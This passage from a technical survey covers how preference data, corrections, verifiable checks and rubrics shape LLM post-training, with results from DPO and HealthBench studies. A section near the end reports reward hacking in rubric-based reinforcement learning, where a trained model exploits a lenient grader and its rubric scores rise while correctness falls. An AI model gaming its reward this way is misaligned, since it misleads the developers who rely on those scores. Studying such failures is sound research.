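|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AIR* | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 17 open models, including the one in training | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Same distribution for good and bad winners |
| Pan and colleagues | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | UltraFeedback, Open Assistant 2 and Mistral models | Skywork reward model | Held roughly constant, then varied |
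| Pang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, after SFT | UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback's own ratings | Zero |
| Geng and colleagues | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B | None; the larger model wins | Above 0.55 on a five-point scale |

The starting model can't explain the conflict between *AIR*, Pan and colleagues, and Geng and colleagues, since they all used the same one.

The zero gap between winners' and losers' scores largely explains the result from Pang and colleagues, because the labels recorded no measured difference in quality. Llama's win rate fell from 3.73% to below 3% after training on either set of these pairs, while DPO on the full dataset raised it to 9.37%. Comparing two sets of uninformative labels can't show how much a good winner helps when the label is informative.

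Pang and colleagues also trained Llama with DPO on the clear pairs, then with SFT on the winners of 7,387 pairs with small gaps. This raised its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.37% to 14.42% but lowered its Arena-Hard score from 20.4% to 16.6%. The method depends on the winners being worth imitating. SFT on all of UltraFeedback's winners, without DPO, reduced the AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 0.27%.

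*AIR* and Geng and colleagues may both be right if winner quality matters only up to a point. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models. Better winners helped until they came from a model about as good as the one in training, after which further improvement added little. Widening the gap between winner and loser beyond about 0.55 points also made no difference. The winners scoring 6 or less in *AIR* could have been below the point where winner quality stops mattering much, but the two studies used different scales, so there is no direct way to check. Unless every prompt in *AIR* supplied both good and bad winners, the groups may also have differed in prompt difficulty.

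A threshold doesn't fit the results from Pan and colleagues as well, because their model kept improving as the winners went from "high" to "best". The choice of benchmarks may explain some of the difference. Geng and colleagues averaged 11 benchmarks, most of them with checkable answers. In Pan and colleagues' results on UltraFeedback, going from "low" to "best" winners added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the responses, but only 1.1 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *AIR* shows a similar pattern. Adding high-scoring pairs to a recipe that already controlled the gap raised the model's score by 3.45 points on WildBench, which also uses a model as judge, but did not raise it on LiveBench, which has checkable answers. Better winners may therefore improve how responses read more than how often they are correct.

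The scorers probably don't measure quality in the same way either. *AIR* separately compared Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with the Skywork reward model that Pan and colleagues used. Skywork did much better on a standard test of reward models, but training on pairs labelled by Llama produced a model that scored 1.4 points higher on average.

The amount of training data is another possible explanation. Geng and colleagues used the 271,000 prompts of the Tülu 3 recipe, while Pan and colleagues had 41,633 from UltraFeedback and *AIR* sampled 30,000 pairs. Geng and colleagues reached 36.1% on AlpacaEval 2 with weak winners and many prompts, close to the 36.5% that Pan and colleagues reached with the best winners and far fewer prompts. More pairs might make up for weaker winners, but none of these studies varied both the number of pairs and the quality of the winners.

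### How weak responses can point to a better one

Pan and colleagues call it "intuitively unreasonable" to expect DPO to produce responses much better than the winners. But a formula in the same paper shows how it can. Suppose the winners come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the losers, independently, from a distribution $\pi_l$. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

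A response gains probability if it is relatively more common among winners than among losers, even if it is rare in both. Suppose a small model writes the winners, a smaller one writes the losers, and the model in training is already better than both. The frequencies below are invented, and the last column is calculated from the formula with $\beta = 1$.

| Type of response | Model before training | Winners | Losers | Model after training |
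|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 30% | 2% | 1% | 44% |
| Adequate | 50% | 60% | 50% | 44% |
| Poor | 20% | 38% | 49% | 11% |

SFT on the winners would lower the share of excellent responses towards 2%. DPO raises it to 44%, because excellent responses are twice as common among the winners as among the losers. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula would raise that ratio to the tenth power and give excellent responses 99% of the probability, although real training is unlikely to reach that optimum.

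If the losers come from the reference policy and $\beta = 1$, the reference policy cancels and the trained policy matches the distribution of winners. DPO then amounts to imitation, and the quality of the winners limits the quality of the model. Pan and colleagues found something close to this when they kept the winners fixed and drew new losers from the model as it trained. DPO and SFT scored nearly the same, at 37.6% and 35.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with UltraFeedback prompts. When the losers come from a weaker model, as in the Qwen pairs, the comparison adds information about which direction to improve in.

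In the table, the winners included a few excellent responses. Training can also favour responses better than any in the dataset. Geng and colleagues showed this with a deliberately silly measure of quality, the number of bold headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 5.9 before training.

| Training | Average number of headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
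| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |

No response in these pairs had more headings than the model already wrote, but DPO taught it to turn almost every word into one.

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) contains a derivation that helps to explain this. Describe each response by a list of features $\phi(x, y)$, and suppose that training multiplies its reference probability by $e^{v \cdot \phi(x,y)}$, up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. A DPO update then moves the weights $v$ in the direction

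$$\phi(x, y_w) - \phi(x, y_l)$$

If the only feature is the number of headings, a pair in which a response with 3 headings was preferred to one with 2 has a difference of 1, so every update raises the weight on headings. Once that weight reaches 0.5, a response with 3 headings has gained a factor of $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.6, over a response with 2. A response with 10 headings has gained a factor of $e^{4}$, or about 55, over the same response, although no pair contained a response with 10 headings.

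Pan and colleagues prove that DPO leaves a response's probability unchanged if no pair could contain it. But their analysis treats responses separately, while a real language model uses the same parameters for all of them, which makes extrapolation possible. The 81 headings also show that extrapolation can go too far. Few readers would want a response with that many, but a ranking gives only the direction of a preference and doesn't show how far that preference extends.

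The idea is older than DPO. In 2019, Brown, Goo and colleagues published T-REX, a method that learned a reward from ranked demonstrations of Atari games and simulated robot movement. The demonstrations were all mediocre, but an agent trained on the learned reward often did better than the best of them, because the reward reflected what made some demonstrations better than others.

Geng and colleagues prove that this can work in a much simpler setting than a language model. A student and two teachers each sort points into two classes, and each is a direction in a space with $d$ dimensions. Accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the correct one. Training pushes the student towards the better teacher's answers and away from the worse teacher's, so it moves along the difference between their directions. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles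 for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. The student starts to improve if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, n$$

where $n$ measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own error.

If the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 70% and 60%, the cosines are about 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, and the left side is about 0.096. The student therefore improves if $n$ is below about 0.12. In high dimensions, unrelated errors are almost at right angles, so $n$ is usually close to zero. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve the student. Training still has to stop in time, or the student picks up the teachers' errors.

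The 90% figure rests on the assumption that the teachers' errors are independent of the student's. Real language models learn from similar text and may share many mistakes, which would make $n$ larger.

### When training learns the wrong difference

DPO amplifies whatever distinguishes winners from losers, whether or not it is related to quality. If emojis appeared in 20% of winners and 5% of losers, DPO would favour emojis just as it would favour excellent responses.

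Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, paired responses from Gemma-2-9B with responses from the weaker Mistral-7B and always labeled Gemma's the winner. Gemma used more emojis, and so did the models trained on these pairs. Llama-3.2-1B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 14.2% to 10.3%. When a reward model picked the winners in the same pairs, it picked Mistral's response about 30% of the time, and the win rate rose to 20.0%. The difference came entirely from the labels.

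This may also explain why a stronger model's answers worked so poorly as winners in the experiment by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues. *AIR* reports a clearer case. The average over three benchmarks was 15.9 when high-scoring winners always came from other models and low-scoring losers from the model in training, compared with 29.4 when either kind of response could win. The researchers suggest that the model learned superficial signs of where a response came from, and that training suppressed the model's own way of writing.

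The pairs that Geng and colleagues built had the same weakness in principle, since the larger Qwen model always won. They may have worked because the two Qwen models belong to one family and write in similar ways. GPT-4o also chose the larger model's response in 80.5% of pairs, and using GPT-4o's labels instead gave about the same average, 62.9. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) states the more general requirement that no irrelevant feature should help predict which response won.

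Pairs from a single model family can still make a model worse. When Geng and colleagues paired responses from Qwen 72B with responses from Qwen 32B or 14B, training made Tülu worse, although these pairs contained some of the best responses in the study. During training, Tülu became less likely to produce either response in a pair. They suspect that it was learning to avoid good behaviour, because even the losers were much better than its own responses. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), pairs from a 7B and a 3B search model reduced Qwen3-8B's score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions.

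### A fact that no pair contains

Extrapolation works when the quality developers want varies between winners and losers in a way the model can continue, but the time on the clock tower doesn't vary that way. A label that ranks 11:20 above 11:50 doesn't indicate that the correct time is 15:26, and continuing in the same direction leads to 10:50, which is even further off. If annotators had instead chosen whichever time was closer, 11:50 would have won, but the label would show only that the correct time was after 11:35.

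Other pairs could still help indirectly by strengthening an ability the model already has. If the model reads this dial correctly in 5% of its responses, training that favours careful descriptions of other pictures might raise that share. But the labels don't include the time this clock shows, and the formula for the ideal DPO policy multiplies the reference probability, so a response that the model never gives stays at zero.

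Pairs of wrong answers can contain more information when the labeler knows the right answer. Geng and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which the winner was wrong but closer to the truth than the loser. Training on such pairs improved results on knowledge crosswords and biographies. Many such comparisons could narrow down an answer, as "earlier" and "later" hints would narrow down a time.

The benchmark results from Geng and colleagues are consistent with this limit. Training on the Qwen pairs raised Tülu's score by 11.4 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, but by only 2.1 on PopQA, which asks about people, places and works, many of them obscure. This may be partly because the two Qwen models did about equally badly on PopQA, scoring 15.7 and 15.4, so their responses offered almost no difference to learn from. But Llama 3.2 3B beat Llama 3.2 1B by 5.5 points on the same test, and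 pairs from those two models raised Tülu's score by only 0.7. The original Tülu 3 pairs, which had much better winners, raised it by the same amount.

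## Corrections, checked answers and rubrics

Comparing 11:50 with 11:20 can't add the correct time, 15:26, to the training data, but a person who can read the dial can add it by writing a correction. A developer who already knows the time could also check each response against it, or list what a good description should get right and score each response against the list. Each of these methods needs someone who knows more about the answer than which of two responses is better.

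### Correcting the faulty segments

Yu and colleagues collected corrections for about 1,400 prompts. Muffin, the model they wanted to improve, answered questions about pictures. Annotators rewrote only the segments of its answers that didn't match the picture. The corrected answers averaged 64 words, with 2.65 corrected segments each. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

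The original and the correction then form a preference pair, with the correction as the winner. An annotator working on the clock tower example no longer has to decide whether invented people are worse than wrong colours. If the annotator corrects response B, the losing response contains 11:20 and the winning one contains 15:26.

In symbols, the three-part difference between a winner and a loser that Yu and colleagues describe is

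$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

where $Y_p$ is the intended behaviour, $Y_s$ is shallow bias, such as favourite words, and $Y_n$ is linguistic noise. Two separately written responses differ in all three. If an annotator changes 11:20 to 15:26 and leaves the rest alone, nearly all of the difference is $Y_p$.

Most of the text in such a pair is the same on both sides, so Yu and colleagues give the corrected parts more weight. Ordinary DPO adds up the log probabilities of a response's tokens, the words or parts of words that a model writes one at a time. Their version, dense direct preference optimization, replaces $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ in the DPO loss with

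$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right], \qquad N = |y_u| + \gamma\,|y_c|$$

Here $y_u$ contains the unchanged tokens, $y_c$ the corrected ones, and $y_{<i}$ the tokens before token $i$. Dividing by $N$ keeps length from dominating the score. Yu and colleagues set $\gamma = 5$, so if an annotator corrects 4 tokens out of 60, those tokens carry 26% of the weight instead of 7%.

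People then checked each model's responses to 146 test prompts for hallucinations:

| Model | Responses with any hallucination | Responses with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 74.7% | 33.6% |
| Muffin after training on VQAv2 only | 65.1% | 34.3% |
| The same, plus corrections with ordinary DPO | 57.5% | 21.9% |
| The same, plus corrections with the weighted loss | 55.5% | 21.9% |
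| GPT-4V | 45.9% | 22.6% |

The paper's headline result, a 34.8% fall in the hallucination rate, is the relative fall for objects, from 33.6% to 21.9%. For all types of hallucination, the relative fall was about 26%, and half of that came from training on VQAv2, a dataset of short human answers to questions about pictures. The weighted loss reduced the number of responses with a hallucination only from 84 to 81, which could easily be chance.

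The corrections seem to have been very efficient. Yu and colleagues also trained the model on 2,200 ranking labels about hallucination from another project, LLaVA-RLHF, and about 200 corrections lowered the hallucination rate as much as those labels did. However, the datasets came from different projects, so the type of label wasn't the only difference. The comparison also counts examples rather than time, and correcting a description probably takes longer than choosing between two.

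The corrected response is "factually optimal", as Yu and colleagues call it, only if the annotator finds every error and knows how to correct it. An annotator who misreads the minute hand might change 11:20 to 15:20. The label preferring 15:20 would be right, since that is closer to the truth, but the model would still learn a wrong time.

A description without errors may also leave out much of the picture. GPT-4V mentioned 2.1 times as many objects per response as the trained model. On LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4 scores the responses, training raised Muffin's conversation score from 89.3 to 93.1 but lowered its detailed description score from 79.7 to 75.3.

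### Who makes the edits

A stronger model can take the annotator's place. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, who developed Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), use one in Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR). The model in training writes a response, and GPT-4-turbo revises it to be clearer, more correct and more engaging while keeping most of the text. CLAIR always treats the revision as the preferred response, without anyone checking it.

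In one example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote that two of the five restaurants in a table were in Paris. GPT-4-turbo corrected the number to three, but also added that Paris is an iconic culinary capital, which didn't correct any error.

Training Llama on the revisions with APO-zero closed 45% of its gap with GPT-4-turbo on MixEval-Hard at the best checkpoint, a gain of 7.65 points. The average gain over all checkpoints was only 2.93 points, and training on the revisions with ordinary DPO improved the model little. On AlpacaEval 2, training on pairs of Llama's own responses raised the score by 7.63 points, compared with 5.08 for the revisions.

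Meta also used human revisions when it developed the Llama 3.1 models. If an annotator chooses the better of two responses and then edits it, the developer gets a three-way ranking, with the edited response first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. The edit shows how the chosen response could improve, which an ordinary ranking label does not. But the edited response may still not be the best answer, especially if the chosen response was poor. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues think Meta's process aimed to widen differences in quality rather than keep differences in wording small.

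*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) used different annotators to judge responses and to edit them. Three to five annotators wrote 50 to 250 words of feedback on each response. Other annotators then edited the response, using the feedback from the three who agreed most about how helpful the response was. This produced 14,461 edited responses for training.

The project left out responses that most annotators found perfectly helpful, because nobody could meaningfully improve them, and responses that most found not helpful at all, because those needed a complete rewrite. Editing therefore works best on responses that are partly right.

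Early on, editors often ignored the feedback and made the changes they thought were needed. These edits shortened the responses by 122 characters on average, perhaps because deleting text is easier than writing it. Wang and colleagues had the tasks redone and used the poor edits as the rejected responses in comparisons with the better ones.

They also trained a model to make the edits. After learning to imitate human edits, it still left about 30% of responses unchanged, even when the feedback described clear problems. Human editors keep most of the original text, so copying a response gets most of the tokens right. Yu and colleagues had weighted the corrected tokens because of the same imbalance. Wang and colleagues instead stopped the copying with reinforcement learning that penalised unchanged responses.

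With the feedback and editing models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's score on Arena-Hard rose from 62.4 to 74.8. In a small human test of a larger version of the system on another model, annotators preferred the edited response on 16 prompts and the original on 7, and rated 21 about the same. On Arena-Hard, an editing model trained without feedback scored 84.5, no better than making no edits (85.0), while the matching version with feedback scored 86.4. The differences between these three scores are within the margin of error, but they fit the idea that an editing model needs feedback on what is wrong with a response.

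### Corrections in another model's style

If the corrector rewrites a response in a different style, the pair again contains the shallow differences that Yu and colleagues wanted to remove. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues say such differences are why a stronger model's fresh answers generally worked less well as winners than its revisions. With fresh answers as winners, all four methods that trained on both the winner and the loser made Llama worse on the June version of MixEval-Hard, but two of them improved it slightly on the August 2024 version.

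Their revisions were not very small, though. A revision and its original shared 43% of their distinct tokens, compared with 39% for two separate Llama responses and 24% for a Llama response and the stronger model's fresh answer. Turning an original into its revision took about 1,100 single-character changes on average. Annotators who repair two or three segments probably stay much closer to the original, but the experiment didn't include human corrections.

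Using only the better text does not always solve the problem. Yu and colleagues trained their finished model to imitate 1,200 picture descriptions by GPT-4V. It then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and the share of responses with a hallucination rose from 55.5% to 75.3%, slightly above Muffin's original rate. They suggest the model had learned to give details it could not see well enough to get right. A correction to 15:26 carries the same risk if the model can't read dials, since it may learn to state an exact time without learning to read the clock.

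Imitating another model can also work well. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on responses written by a 70B model and then edited by their system. The trained model's Arena-Hard score rose from 18.3 to 55.5, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 20.9% to 41.5%. Text in another model's style is therefore not harmful in itself. But language models judged both tests, and they may miss the kind of invented detail that people found in the picture descriptions.

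### Checking the answer

For some tasks, a program can compare a response with a known answer or run it against tests, so nobody has to judge which response looks better. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built an early benchmark that uses such checks. They took prompts from five existing automatically checked tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and following instructions. Four language models each wrote 32 responses per prompt, and the original checks marked every response right or wrong.

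The researchers removed prompts on which a model's responses were all correct or all incorrect, because no judge could pick a better one. They usually also removed prompts with fewer than 10% or more than 90% correct responses, partly to exclude lucky guesses. This left 2,555 prompts with 81,760 responses. Pairing a correct response with an incorrect one gives a preference pair whose winner is correct according to the check.

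The table shows how often several judges picked the correct response in these pairs, where guessing would give 50%:

| Judge | Mathematics | Science | Programming | Average of all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B, a reward model | 79% | 59% | 68% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5, prompted as a judge | 86% | 63% | 54% | 68% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 65% | 57% | 49% | 61% |
| A simple rule based on length | 50% | 48% | 31% | 46% |

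Even the best reward model was wrong on almost a third of pairs. Taking labels from the check instead of a reward model would avoid passing those errors on.

Correct answers are not always the ones people prefer. Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and collected 12,190 votes on the trained models in Chatbot Arena. A reward model's accuracy on human preferences predicted the votes better than its accuracy on the checked pairs. A developer who wants correct answers might reasonably choose a different reward model than a developer who wants popular answers.

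Developers now often use the result of the check as the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a response receives 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, with no ranking labels or reward model. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as very effective for mathematics and code. For the clock tower, a program could extract the time from each response and reward only 15:26. Both 11:50 and 11:20 would receive 0, so neither would count as good just because it ranked above the other.

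Unlike a correction, a check doesn't show the model the right answer, so the model has to produce it at least once. If it reads the dial correctly in 5% of responses and writes 16 independent ones, all 16 will be wrong 44% of the time. GRPO, a common training algorithm, compares each reward with the average for the same prompt, so the model learns nothing from a set in which every reward is zero.

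A correct final answer can also come from poor work. Someone who guesses on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria (2026)* describes work on penalising faulty steps in mathematical reasoning that an answer check would accept. Tests can also be too weak. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, passing the two easiest tests earned the reward.

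Many tasks have no such check. A program that checks only for "15:26" would give full marks to a description with the wrong flags and several invented people. Text matching also can't measure whether a description is clear.

### Scoring the clock tower with a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria, each with a weight. A person or a model decides whether the response meets each one, and the score is the share of the total weight that it earns. In the notation of Gunjal and colleagues,

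$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j(x, y)$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. A checked answer is the special case with only one criterion.

Here is a rubric for the clock tower, with invented weights:

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B | Corrected description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the time as 15:26 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
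| Does not invent clock faces | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Does not give the flags the wrong colours | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Does not misplace the flags | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Does not invent people | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 4 (33%) | 3 (25%) | 12 (100%) |

A ranking label would record only that A beat B. The rubric also shows that both are poor and where each went wrong. A would score 33% no matter which other response the annotator had seen, so the score measures absolute quality by the rubric's criteria.

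The order of A and B still depends on a judgement about which errors are worse. If the rubric deducted 3 points for invented clock faces and 2 for invented people, B would beat A by 33% to 25%. Whoever wrote the rubric has made the choice that annotators could not agree on, so the labels are consistent, but the weights may still be wrong.

The rubric also has gaps. "A clock tower shows 15:26" would score 100%, although the user asked for a detailed description. The corrected description would also score 100% if a false history of the tower were added at the end.

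Scores on different prompts are comparable only in a limited sense. Unless the developer also weights the prompts, half the points on a question about spelling count as much as half the points on a question about chest pain, so Whitfill and Slocum's medical example would still be a problem.

Developers can combine rubrics with automatic checks. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards (2026)*, a program checks any criterion whose content it can extract and compare with a known target, and a language model judges the rest. For example, the program could check the time on the clock, while the model checks for invented people.

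### HealthBench

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice, scores responses with rubrics. According to *ClinConsensus (2026)*, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation, and GPT-4.1 grades the responses. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, so a response can lose points for doing something harmful.

Physicians sometimes disagree about whether a response meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench (2026)* notes that 94.1% of the cases it studied had exactly two graders, so most disagreements had no majority. A rubric can thus split a difficult comparison into smaller judgements, some of which are still difficult.

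The weights are open to dispute too. *GAPS (2025)* criticises HealthBench for writing and weighting its criteria without a transparent reason for putting one above another. It proposes deriving criteria from clinical guidelines. The guidelines would show where each criterion came from, but someone would still have to decide how much each one matters when a response meets some and fails others.

Adding up points also lets small merits offset a serious error. One rubric from Gunjal and colleagues concerns a patient with severe acidosis. A formula gives a total bicarbonate requirement of 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to give only about 150 in the first four hours, to avoid correcting the acidosis too fast. A response that recommended all 780 at once would lose the 5 points for a safe dose, but it could still earn 5 for using the formula and 3 for using the patient's data,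 out of 22 positive points.

### Training on rubrics

In one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. For the rubric methods in the table, a language model read the whole rubric and gave each response one rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than adding up fixed weights.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
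|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by o3-mini, without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric by o3-mini, with the reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics helped, but o3-mini wrote more useful ones when it could see a good answer. Whoever writes a rubric needs relevant knowledge, just as a corrector does. HealthBench also scores responses with rubrics, so it favours models trained on them. A separate set of multiple-choice science questions is a fairer test, and on those questions the best rubric method beat rating without a rubric by up to a relative 7%.

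In another version of the experiment, the model scored 37.2% whether or not its training rubrics included negative criteria ("pitfalls" to avoid). Gunjal and colleagues suggest that o3-mini could not predict which mistakes the model would make.

### Errors that no criterion mentions

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well medical rubrics catch errors. They took responses by OpenAI's o3 and had another model insert one error into each, such as a wrong dose or an invented study, while leaving the rest almost unchanged. Twelve clinical reviewers examined a sample, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

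On HealthBench, the rubrics most often gave both versions the same score. If ties count as half, the rubrics favoured the original 59.9% of the time, against 50% for chance. They favoured it in a majority of pairs for only 3 of the 13 types of error. In one example, an answer with a dose a hundred times too high scored the same as the safe version.

Rubrics caught errors more often when a criterion stated the specific fact that the error altered. But a response can contain many numbers, and a rubric writer can't write a criterion for every way each might be wrong. Dosage errors were among those that rubrics caught least often, even though the clinicians strongly agreed that these errors mattered.

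Farrow and colleagues then checked the claims in 380 of the tied pairs with a search engine. This caught the inserted error in about 78% of the pairs, but it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original responses. Nobody could tell how many of the flagged claims were real mistakes without further checking.

Models can learn to exploit such gaps during training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific rubrics. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini to decide whether a response met each criterion, and others used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies reviewed the decisions.

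The weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, made more mistakes in the model's favour as training went on. The whole panel rejected 39% of the criteria that this grader had newly marked as met early in medical training, and 65% by the end. Often the response had met only part of a criterion, or the grader had credited something that the response only implied. With the stronger grader, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

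Better grading solved only part of the problem. After medical training with the stronger grader, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

The rubrics probably contributed to this, because 90.2% of their weight rewarded responses for including something and only 8.6% for being correct or leaving something out. Longer responses have more chances to include what a rubric rewards. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this link is a correlation, and that their panel consisted of models, which may share blind spots with the graders.

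Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tested a remedy. They treat the ordinary rubric score as recall, the share of the desired content that a response covers, and add precision, the share of its sentences that are both true and necessary. The reward combines the two:

$$r = \frac{(1 + \beta^2)\,\mathrm{Prec} \times \mathrm{Rec}}{\beta^2\,\mathrm{Prec} + \mathrm{Rec}}$$

In this formula, $\beta$ sets the importance of recall relative to precision and is unrelated to the drift penalty. With $\beta = 1$, a response with 90% recall and 30% precision scores 0.45. If cutting false and repetitive sentences raises its precision to 60%, the score rises to 0.72.

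With GPT-5.4 as the judge, a model rewarded only for recall beat the original model on 10.6% of medical prompts. Adding precision to the reward raised the win rate to 68.0% and made responses much shorter, while rubric coverage stayed about the same. On HealthBench, the win rate rose from 22.1% to 74.1%.

This method still depends on a language model to recognise false sentences. It also counts a sentence as necessary only if it helps to meet one of the rubric's criteria. If the rubric omits an important side effect, a response that warns about it would get no credit for the warning and would lose precision.

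## How to design a preference dataset

Corrections and rubrics take more of an annotator's time than a ranking does, so developers can't collect every kind of feedback on every prompt. They have to choose which responses to show, what to ask, whom to ask and how often, and which answers to keep. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA made most of these choices for one dataset and reports tests of several of them.

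### Which responses to show

Neither the source of a response nor its position on the screen should predict whether it wins. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the second response won 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%. Stronger models may have written the second response more often, or annotators may have favoured the response they read last. Showing each annotator the responses in a random order, and recording that order, would have helped distinguish these explanations.

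Some prompts are so vague that annotators can only guess which response is better. *When Data is the Algorithm* used a language model to rate the prompts in five public datasets. The model rated 35% of the prompts in HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset, as average or worse because they lacked context or left the user's intention unclear. A developer can rewrite or drop such prompts before paying annotators to judge the responses.

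In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used their reward model's mistakes to choose new pairs. They tested the model on pairs that people had already labelled and recorded the probability $p$ it gave to the correct winner. If $p$ was 0.5 or less, they fetched up to eight similar unlabelled pairs. Otherwise they fetched $8(1-p)$, rounded up, so two pairs at $p = 0.75$ and one at $p = 0.95$. Language models then labelled the new pairs. This directs effort to comparisons that are hard for the reward model, but some of those are hard because neither response is better.

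### What to ask

The HelpSteer2-Preference annotators first rated each response on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They then compared the two responses and could call either one slightly better, better or much better, or answer "neither response is valid".

Wang and colleagues wanted annotators to look closely for small differences, so they did not allow ties. In their guidelines, they told annotators to prefer the shorter response if two seemed equal in every other way. Annotators therefore recorded true ties as slight preferences for the shorter response, and a reward model could learn this preference for brevity.

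The guidelines illustrate "neither response is valid" with a question about what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. One response says 8 pm and the other 10 pm, but the correct answer is 5 am the next day, or 4 am during daylight saving time. Wang and colleagues excluded these judgements from the final preferences, so the option kept invalid responses from being recorded as preferred but gave the model nothing to learn from the failure.

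Ratings and preferences for the same responses usually agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, and these preferences recorded differences too small for the five-point scale.

Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on each kind of label. They tried two ways to include the strength of a preference, $m$, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

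$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m) \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(\Delta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the winner's score minus the loser's. The margin loss requires a wider gap when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss weights a "much better" pair as if it appeared three times. If a reward model ranks such a pair correctly with a gap of 1, the ordinary loss is 0.31, the scaled loss 0.94 and the margin loss 2.13.

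The table shows scores on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 response pairs with designated winners.

| Training labels | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Preferences without strength | 91.5 |
| Preferences, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Preferences, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then the same ratings converted to pairs | 92.9 |
| Ratings, then preferences with the scaled loss | 93.7 |

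When the loss made good use of preference strength, preferences did about as well as ratings, and combining the two did best. But the differences are small, and some of them could be due to Wang and colleagues choosing learning rates and checkpoints by RewardBench score.

The kind of label mattered more for DPO. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a length-adjusted win rate of 38.1% on AlpacaEval 2 before DPO. DPO on the preferences raised it to 40.4%, while DPO on pairs made from the ratings lowered it to 32.6%. Both lowered the model's Arena-Hard score, but the converted ratings lowered it more.

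These strength ratings still can't be used to decide trade-offs between prompts. Under the guidelines, a right answer is "much better" than a wrong one whether the question is about a film's release date or a dose of medicine. Asking what an improvement is worth, as Whitfill and Slocum did, is a better way to decide these trade-offs.

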